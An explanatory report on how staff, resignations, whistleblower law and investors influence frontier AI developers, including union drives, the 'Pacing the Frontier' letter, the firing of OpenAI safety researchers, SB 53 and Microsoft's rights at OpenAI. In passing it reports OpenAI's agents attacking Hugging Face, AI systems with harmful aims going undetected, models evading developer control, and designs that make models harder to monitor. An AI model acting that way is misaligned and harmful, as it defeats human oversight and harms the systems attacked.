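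The organisers of a union drive at Google DeepMind in the UK wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. Google rejected their request for union recognition but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report.

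At the start of December, DeepMind staff had not yet voted in the ballot on union recognition. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the ballot would cover 1,200 staff and that the organisers wanted a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind's management replied that employees could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Management is largely right about what a ballot can achieve. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through a ballot can make the employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can bargain over anything else only if the employer agrees.

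The union has not yet won recognition or changed a contract. In November Google let recruiters from a third union, Prospect, into its British offices, but *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right of access.

Even so, a union could make a collective threat more credible. Strikers normally hope to keep the job and unvested shares they would lose by resigning, so more people can risk taking part, and they can stop once they get what they want. Steinhorn, who writes for a newsletter sympathetic to organised labour, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about losing people. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but that DeepMind's staff were not close to one. Google could also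 weaken a strike confined to London by moving some of the work there to its California offices.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action by employees of frontier developers came on 28 July 2026 with a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI could greatly improve the future, but that this was not guaranteed. They said the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they wrote, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. So they asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

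The letter's website listed 1,171 names soon after the launch. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

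The signatories asked nothing of their own employers and did not threaten to leave. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Others had stronger views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a ban on AI development, even an indefinite one.

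The wording was mild enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He suspected that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought that many people would not have signed a call to stop.

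The signatories took their request to Washington because they did not believe that companies could solve the problem by agreeing with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 2 each if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Learning that the other company's staff would prefer to slow down does not change these payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both, but somebody has to detect the racing and impose the penalty.

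### Did the letter change the leaders' minds?

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay that went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Other leaders quickly responded. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei and Altman also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which the letter had not asked for.

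Some company leaders had taken similar positions before the employees' letter came out, so the employees may not have persuaded them. According to Axios, Anthropic called on 4 June for an internationally coordinated way to pause, more than seven weeks before the letter, which Amodei then signed. The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that he had already discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) later attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers. Either way, Altman was presenting the letter as something OpenAI had contributed to, not as a demand it had to answer. Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the signatories, so pressure from his own staff is unlikely to explain his reaction.

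A shared cause is more likely, since employees and executives were watching the same models and the same incident, and became worried at around the same time. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its model training because of it. Several researchers who signed the letter also mentioned recent events or the speed of progress. The first reason Amodei's essay gives is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

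The letter probably made it somewhat easier for the leaders to call for a slowdown. A chief executive who does so can look as though he is making excuses for falling behind, and he may fear losing his best researchers to a more ambitious company. After July he knew that hundreds of them, along with senior scientists at rival companies, had publicly said they wanted the option to slow down. The title of Amodei's essay also echoes the letter's. But Amodei had already spoken up in June without this support, so the letter may have affected how boldly he spoke more than what he believed.

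Some of the staff's influence may have come earlier and less visibly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, write that Wang coined the term "pacing". Mowshowitz thought that choosing this word over "pause" or "shutdown" was one of the letter's cleverest moves. If the three researchers are right about the term's origin, an employee supplied the language that chief executives later used, and this influence came from persuasion inside the company rather than from any threat.

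The letter's actual request was to the government, where progress was slower. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for legislation.

### 394 signatures and 745

Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". That was about 9% of the company's staff, which numbered about 4,500 in March 2026. In 2023, 745 employees, or 97% of the staff, demanded Altman's return.

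The true share was probably lower than 9%, because OpenAI was hiring fast and reportedly planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, used headcounts from LinkedIn on the day the letter came out:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

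The later count of 394 would put OpenAI's share on this basis at 3.8%. LinkedIn probably overstates the headcount, since anyone, including contractors and former employees, can list a company as their employer. A fair guess is that 4% to 9% of OpenAI's employees signed.

The ten- to twentyfold gap in signing rates is a poor measure of how much less employees cared about the pace of AI than about Altman, because the circumstances differed. In 2023 they had a weekend's warning that the company might collapse, and colleagues were urging each other to sign. In 2026 there was no emergency at the office, and employees lost nothing by not signing. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Losing those people would hurt a company much more than losing the same number of employees at random.

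More importantly, none of the 394 threatened to leave. A walkout could have done OpenAI a great deal of damage, but without a threat, management had little reason to expect one. One reader of Mowshowitz's post similarly argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and that this one was aimed at a government with little interest in ceding control.

A threat to leave is also a poor way to slow a whole industry. The 2023 signatories could credibly threaten to all join Microsoft because they wanted to keep doing the same work under the same boss. If researchers who fear the race leave OpenAI for Anthropic or Google, they slow one company and speed up another. To slow the industry, they would have to quit frontier research altogether or make the same threat at every leading company at once. A joint threat would be much harder to organise than a letter, though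 the list of signatories at least shows who might be willing.

### What successful staff action seems to need

Five conditions could explain why some of these efforts worked: a narrow demand, a believable threat, staff who are hard to replace, support from some managers, and no other supplier ready to take the work if the company refuses it.

| Action | Narrow demand | Believable threat | Scarce staff | Support in management | Substitute supplier | Result |
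|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Partly | Some resignations | Yes | Little in public | Yes | Google left Maven |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Not relevant | Altman returned |
| Pentagon letter, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Yes | OpenAI signed a deal |
| Classified work, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Google signed a deal |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | No | Not yet | Yes | None known | Yes | Undecided |
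| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Strong | Not relevant | Companies endorsed it |

Employees have been most successful when their threat to quit was believable. In both clear successes, people had quit or seemed ready to, although the dozen who resigned over Maven were a tiny share of Google's staff. The employees were hard to replace in every case, so that can't explain why the outcomes differed. Being hard to replace makes a threat to quit more damaging, but it doesn't help employees who never make one.

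A narrow demand helps because managers know exactly what they must do to end the dispute, but it is not enough. The April petitioners asked Google to turn down only one kind of contract and still failed. What the company would lose by agreeing probably matters more than how narrow the demand is. Maven was worth little to Google in 2018, whereas classified work in 2026 gave it access to a customer that all its competitors wanted.

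The value of management's support depends on which managers give it. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April petition, but the executives who controlled the contract did not agree with them. In 2023 the chief technology officer signed first, and the dismissed chief executive was helping the employees. Seeking executives' support can also weaken a petition's demands, because executives sign most readily when asked for something they already want. "Pacing the Frontier" was endorsed by its signatories' companies, but it required nothing of them.

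Maven is evidence against the fifth condition, the lack of a substitute, at least as a requirement for changing a company's decision. Google dropped the contract even though the Pentagon could find other contractors. The lack of a substitute matters more afterwards, because if another company takes the work, the employees have kept their employer out of it but have not prevented the use they objected to. Managers can also cite the substitute as a reason to keep the contract, arguing that refusing would achieve nothing.

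Six cases are too few to settle any of this, and all of them became public. Staff, like boards, can also influence a company without leaving a record. For example, Google's decision to stay away from weapons work for several years after Maven may have been partly due to fear of another staff revolt.

### Do employees with equity want to slow down?

A more basic objection to relying on employees as a check on frontier developers is that their shares gain value when the company grows quickly, and people who think the work is too dangerous tend not to apply or stay. On this view, the company will move faster if staff have more power. The 2023 letter fits this view well, since it protected a sale of employees' units and led to the removal of directors who had complained about safety reviews. Steinhorn adds that stock options have historically made technology workers less interested in unions.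 In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

The 2026 signatories don't fit this pattern neatly, since many of them presumably held equity too. The 546 at Anthropic signed less than four months before the company's listing, when talk of slowing down might have worried investors. Wealth can also make employees more independent, because those who have already sold shares can better afford to resign.

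But the employees risked little by signing. A slowdown that applied to every company would not make their employers fall behind rivals, and it might protect the leaders from newer competitors. Refusing a classified contract would have made almost no difference to the value of Google's shares. A demand that one company delay a profitable model while its rivals carried on would be a much better test, but none of these employees demanded that. The twelve former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's lawsuit did take a financial risk, but they had already left the company.

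Self-selection may matter more than money, and it doesn't always favour speed. The highest signing rate was at Anthropic, which attracts people who worry about AI and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to Amodei and his mission. If this rival's opinion is even partly true, those employees would strongly support Amodei in slowing down and be much less likely to stop him if he sped up.

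## What happens when researchers resign or are dismissed over safety?

A researcher who thinks her company is being reckless can resign even if no colleagues will leave with her. The company then loses her skill and has one less person inside who would object next time. The public may learn why she left, and a rival may hire her. Losing her slows the company a little if she built models, but if she tested them for dangers, the company can keep developing models just as quickly with worse tests.

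### How much does one departure cost?

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In 2025 it estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 18% leave OpenAI each year and about 11% leave Anthropic. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, so 18% would be roughly 800 departures a year for all reasons, including exhaustion and better offers.

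A company used to that much turnover will barely notice losing one more researcher's labour, unless she is one of the few who can do a particular job. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Part of the gap arose because Anthropic was smaller and hiring fast, and the figures don't show how many people moved because of safety. They also predate Anthropic's stock-market listing, which should eventually make it easier for its staff to sell their shares and leave.

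### The exit that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left around then or soon afterwards, including his sister Daniela and Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. Accounts of the split usually mention disagreements over safety and commercialisation, though Amodei has played down the role of commercialisation. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

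OpenAI lost some of the people behind its best model, but the public learned very little. In a friendly announcement, the company predicted that their new project would probably focus less on products than on research. OpenAI made no visible concession to the people who had left. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It also kept selling access to GPT-3, and two years later it released ChatGPT.

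By far the largest effect was the creation of a rival, Anthropic. Its founders gained formal authority over a frontier developer, which they would never have had at OpenAI, and in 2022 they used it to hold back the first version of their model Claude. They released it in March 2023, after ChatGPT had taken off, and have competed hard ever since. Each additional competitor gives the others more to lose by delaying a release. But Anthropic also gives worried researchers at OpenAI somewhere to go, which should make their threats to leave more believable.

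The departures may also have weakened OpenAI's board in November 2023. Some of the employees most likely to sympathise with its worries had left almost three years earlier. They might have signed the letter for Altman's return anyway, as some safety-minded staff did. But if a group of respected senior researchers had hesitated, the early signatures could have come in more slowly, when the directors most needed time.

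### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. On 14 May 2024, six months after the board crisis, both men announced that they were leaving. Sutskever was polite about it, but Leike wrote three days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Unnamed insiders told reporters that the team never received the promised share.

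OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over the company's alignment work, followed him in August, and Sutskever started his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that summer that about 16 people at OpenAI were working on the long-term risks of AI, down from about 30. Much of the research continued elsewhere, but OpenAI had fewer people to apply it to the company's own models, or to object when it wasn't applied.

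The resignations probably led to one lasting change. On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee, which later asked for two models to be delayed. Altman was a member until September, when he left and Kolter became chair. OpenAI had other reasons to create the committee, since it was starting to train a new model and was being criticized for its treatment of former staff. Even so, the two resignations and the public posts seem to have achieved something that the team's leaders had not managed from inside.

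### Silence in exchange for equity

Until that month, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Its documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone who refused, which would have meant taking back pay they had already earned. The documents also allowed it to exclude former employees from tender offers.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with the same equity who saw a one-in-four chance of losing it would face an expected loss of nearly $500,000 for keeping the freedom to speak. The secrecy clause also hid the scale of the problem, because former employees who had signed could not explain their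 silence.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, while people were wondering why so few former employees talked about OpenAI. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

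OpenAI gave in quickly, and it had clear reasons to. Keeping the provision would have brought in no money if the company never meant to use it, and every current employee had just learned that the same terms applied to their own units. This angered people whose work OpenAI still needed, which a former researcher's warning about a distant danger rarely does.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to do four things:

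- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI responded that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. California legislators later required an anonymous channel, but only one inside the company. There is still no independent organisation to receive concerns, which began to matter a great deal in October 2026.

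### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, and argued that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

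No rival gained from his exit, and Anthropic could presumably replace him. But his posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a remarkably large audience for an engineer little known outside the company. Giving up a well-paid career made him more believable, since he could hardly have been promoting his employer's products or seeking a job at a competitor.

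Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. His reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a bitter former employee.

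Hubinger took less of a risk than it might seem, because he was not contradicting company policy. Anthropic's chief executive had said a year earlier that there was about a 25% chance of AI going really badly. Nobody has reported that Anthropic changed a particular project because of Hubinger's post. It would be a harder test if a senior researcher publicly opposed a model that Anthropic was about to release.

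There is a reasonable case that both men chose correctly, because losing a pretraining researcher slows Anthropic's model development a little, while losing an alignment researcher would make it less safe. But the argument for staying can justify almost anything, since nearly everyone at a frontier developer can claim that their replacement would care less. Coxon complained that whole companies reason this way.

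Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown and promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had received such access. Coxon may have hastened some of this, but he wasn't responsible for most of it, since Anthropic had already called for a way to pause in June and Hugging Face had been attacked in July.

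Within a week of the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", signed an accord with the companies on 29 September, but its measures were voluntary.

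### What former researchers told New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. His claim about code is probably more useful to a legislator, because only somebody who has worked at a frontier developer can describe how its engineers check code, and an inspector could verify the description.

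*'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that two other former researchers testified remotely under subpoena. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, said that the companies were bad at spotting AI systems with harmful aims and getting worse at it. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that before he left he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

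Turner's account illustrates what resignation can add. While he worked at Google, the company did not act on his proposal, and outsiders did not know it existed. After he left, he could tell them that someone had offered the company an alternative, but by then it was too late to affect the contract.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff or researchers to the same New York City Council hearing. When asked to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, called the answer "flippant at best", as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Both sides said they favoured some regulation. Coxon's testimony had not yet led to a law.

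### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

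OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

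The three gave separate accounts of what had happened to them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Korbak and colleagues added in their joint letter that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

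Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the executive had delegated access to her for recruiting and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, largely by reading its written reasoning. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

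They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for a 1 September article about a harder-to-monitor design behind OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the article had undermined their work. Another rumour concerned a board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

Both sides could be telling the truth about much of this. Korbak's job could have required him to talk to METR, and he could still have disclosed something that a policy prohibited him from sharing. Wang's account does not involve a safety warning, which makes a single plan to silence critics somewhat less likely. But OpenAI has asked the public to trust an investigation whose findings it has not released, and the three have good reason to leave out anything that reflects badly on them. People outside the company would need to see the policies, the messages and the dates to determine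 what happened.

An employee who sees METR's main contact escorted out, and cannot find out which rule he broke, will probably avoid METR, whether or not the dismissal was justified. A clear rule, even a strict one, would do less damage.

The three published their letter on 8 October, addressing it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

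OpenAI has since acted on the first. In November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR has not come true. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. None of the three bodies is known to have publicly answered the letter, and OpenAI has not said it will reconsider the dismissals.

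An earlier case at OpenAI was just as hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An employer can almost always give another reason for a dismissal, so a whistleblower's chances often depend on what each side has to prove.

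### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for people in this position. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of the law, including a false statement by the company about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow its own published safety framework. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report dangers that break no law. It is unclear how many people that includes. A court might count everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

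A danger must be very large to count as a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

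Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although developers often hire them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

A broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, and a worker could report any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

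A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation because of the report. The directive generally won't help someone employed in San Francisco under a California contract, though protection for relatives could matter there because, as LawAI notes, both members of a couple often work in AI.

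| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill, not yet law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees, with wider rights for some safety staff | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants and some relatives |
| Which concerns count? | Violations of law; for safety staff, catastrophic risks too | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
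| Who can receive them? | California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people in the company | The company and public authorities; the public only in limited circumstances |
| What can a victim of retaliation get? | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Her job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

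SB 53 helps employees most by making retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and tell the board every quarter what staff have reported. This could give directors some of the information that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

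LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is only 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. Under the federal bill's double back pay, a researcher with a $400,000 salary who was out of work for a year would get $800,000, less than half of what Kokotajlo had in equity. The researcher would have to recover any lost equity as damages.

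Neither law fully addresses OpenAI's old exit agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), but it does not forbid a promise never to criticise the company in the press. The federal bill would also ban retaliation after a job ends, and employees could not sign away its protections. But it protects only reports to officials and managers, so it would not have covered Coxon's posts.

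Menin has proposed a different incentive, giving whistleblowers in New York City a share of the fines their reports lead to, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The size of the fines would matter a lot. For comparison, 30% of the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53 would be $300,000, which is not much to someone with millions in equity.

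The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill, but it had not moved in committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the amendment fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate AI companies.

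### Taking a concern to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco discovers that a new training method makes a model's written reasoning a much less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The method is legal and her managers plan to use it. She describes the problem to someone at METR, and the company dismisses her for sharing confidential information.

SB 53 would probably not protect her. She might be a covered employee, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that the method created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. Harder-to-read reasoning makes such a catastrophe more difficult to prevent, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. Even if she had reasonable cause, METR is not one of the recipients the law lists. California's general whistleblower law would not protect her either, because she is not reporting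 a violation.

Under the federal bill, she would have a better chance of showing that her concern qualified, because she would not need to predict more than 50 casualties. But METR is not among that bill's listed recipients either. If she worked in Paris, she could argue that the company was breaching its duty under the AI Act to reduce serious risks from its most capable models. She would still normally have to tell the company or a public authority, rather than an evaluator in a private conversation.

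An employee who tells METR about a safety problem would be safer if she first reported it to her manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate it, or to California's attorney general. If the company then dismissed her, she could argue that this earlier report was part of the reason. The company would answer that it had dismissed her only for talking to METR, and a clear written policy against doing so would help its case.

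The attorney general may be unable to do much with a researcher's report. LawAI warns that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that it needs access to more technical expertise. METR's staff could understand the problem quickly, but a researcher who tells them has no legal protection.

Legislators could add qualified evaluators to the list of recipients. Companies would object, with some justice, that an evaluator might leak a model's design, which is valuable to competitors. The law could meet much of that objection by covering only evaluators who already have access to the company's models and have agreed to keep trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such agreements with METR, so either company could promise in writing now not to punish employees for raising a safety concern with METR's staff.

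## What can investors make a developer do?

Frontier models cost so much to train that developers have had to raise money repeatedly from investors, who could attach conditions each time. Much of what they asked for is now public. Musk's lawsuit brought OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft into court, and Anthropic had to publish its main contracts before it could list its shares.

### Microsoft's veto at OpenAI

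In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit partnership that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion and got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, and the right to approve what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions". According to GeekWire, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

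Investors holding a majority of the contributed capital had to approve each of these decisions. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it alone could give or withhold that approval.

The veto didn't cover training runs or releases, and it didn't help Microsoft keep Altman in his job in 2023. It mattered only when OpenAI wanted to do something on the list, and the biggest test came six years after the deal.

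Microsoft had more influence in the meantime as the likely source of the next investment. In 2022 OpenAI was hoping for as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that, according to her notes from the time, the most-cited goal inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI must reach this figure to justify the investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

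Microsoft probably wanted the $100 million in revenue as proof that customers would pay, rather than for its own sake, since it was only 1% of $10 billion. But the account of this demand reached the court third-hand, through Murati's notes of what Altman said Microsoft's executives had said. Altman may have presented a goal he already favoured as an investor's demand. In February 2021 he had written to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

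In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and Altman asked whether he had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied. The paid version came out on 1 February, about a week after Microsoft announced the $10 billion investment. But Altman was already aiming for the end of January because OpenAI was turning users away, so Nadella's answer probably changed very little.

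Microsoft also had employees inside OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella told the jury Microsoft had won the right to place 20 full-time employees there, and could in future have one for every ten OpenAI staff. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, so that would be 450 people. The Microsoft employees were there to learn how the technology worked, not to supervise it, but they could have given Microsoft a much better view of OpenAI than the nonprofit's part-time directors had.

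Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. In 2017 Microsoft had declined to supply cheap computing for an OpenAI project to beat professional players of the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI went to Google instead. By 2023 neither company could leave the other so easily. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, according to GeekWire. He had made Microsoft rely on OpenAI for its most important technology, so a threat to cut OpenAI off was hard to believe.

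### SoftBank's deadline and Microsoft's price

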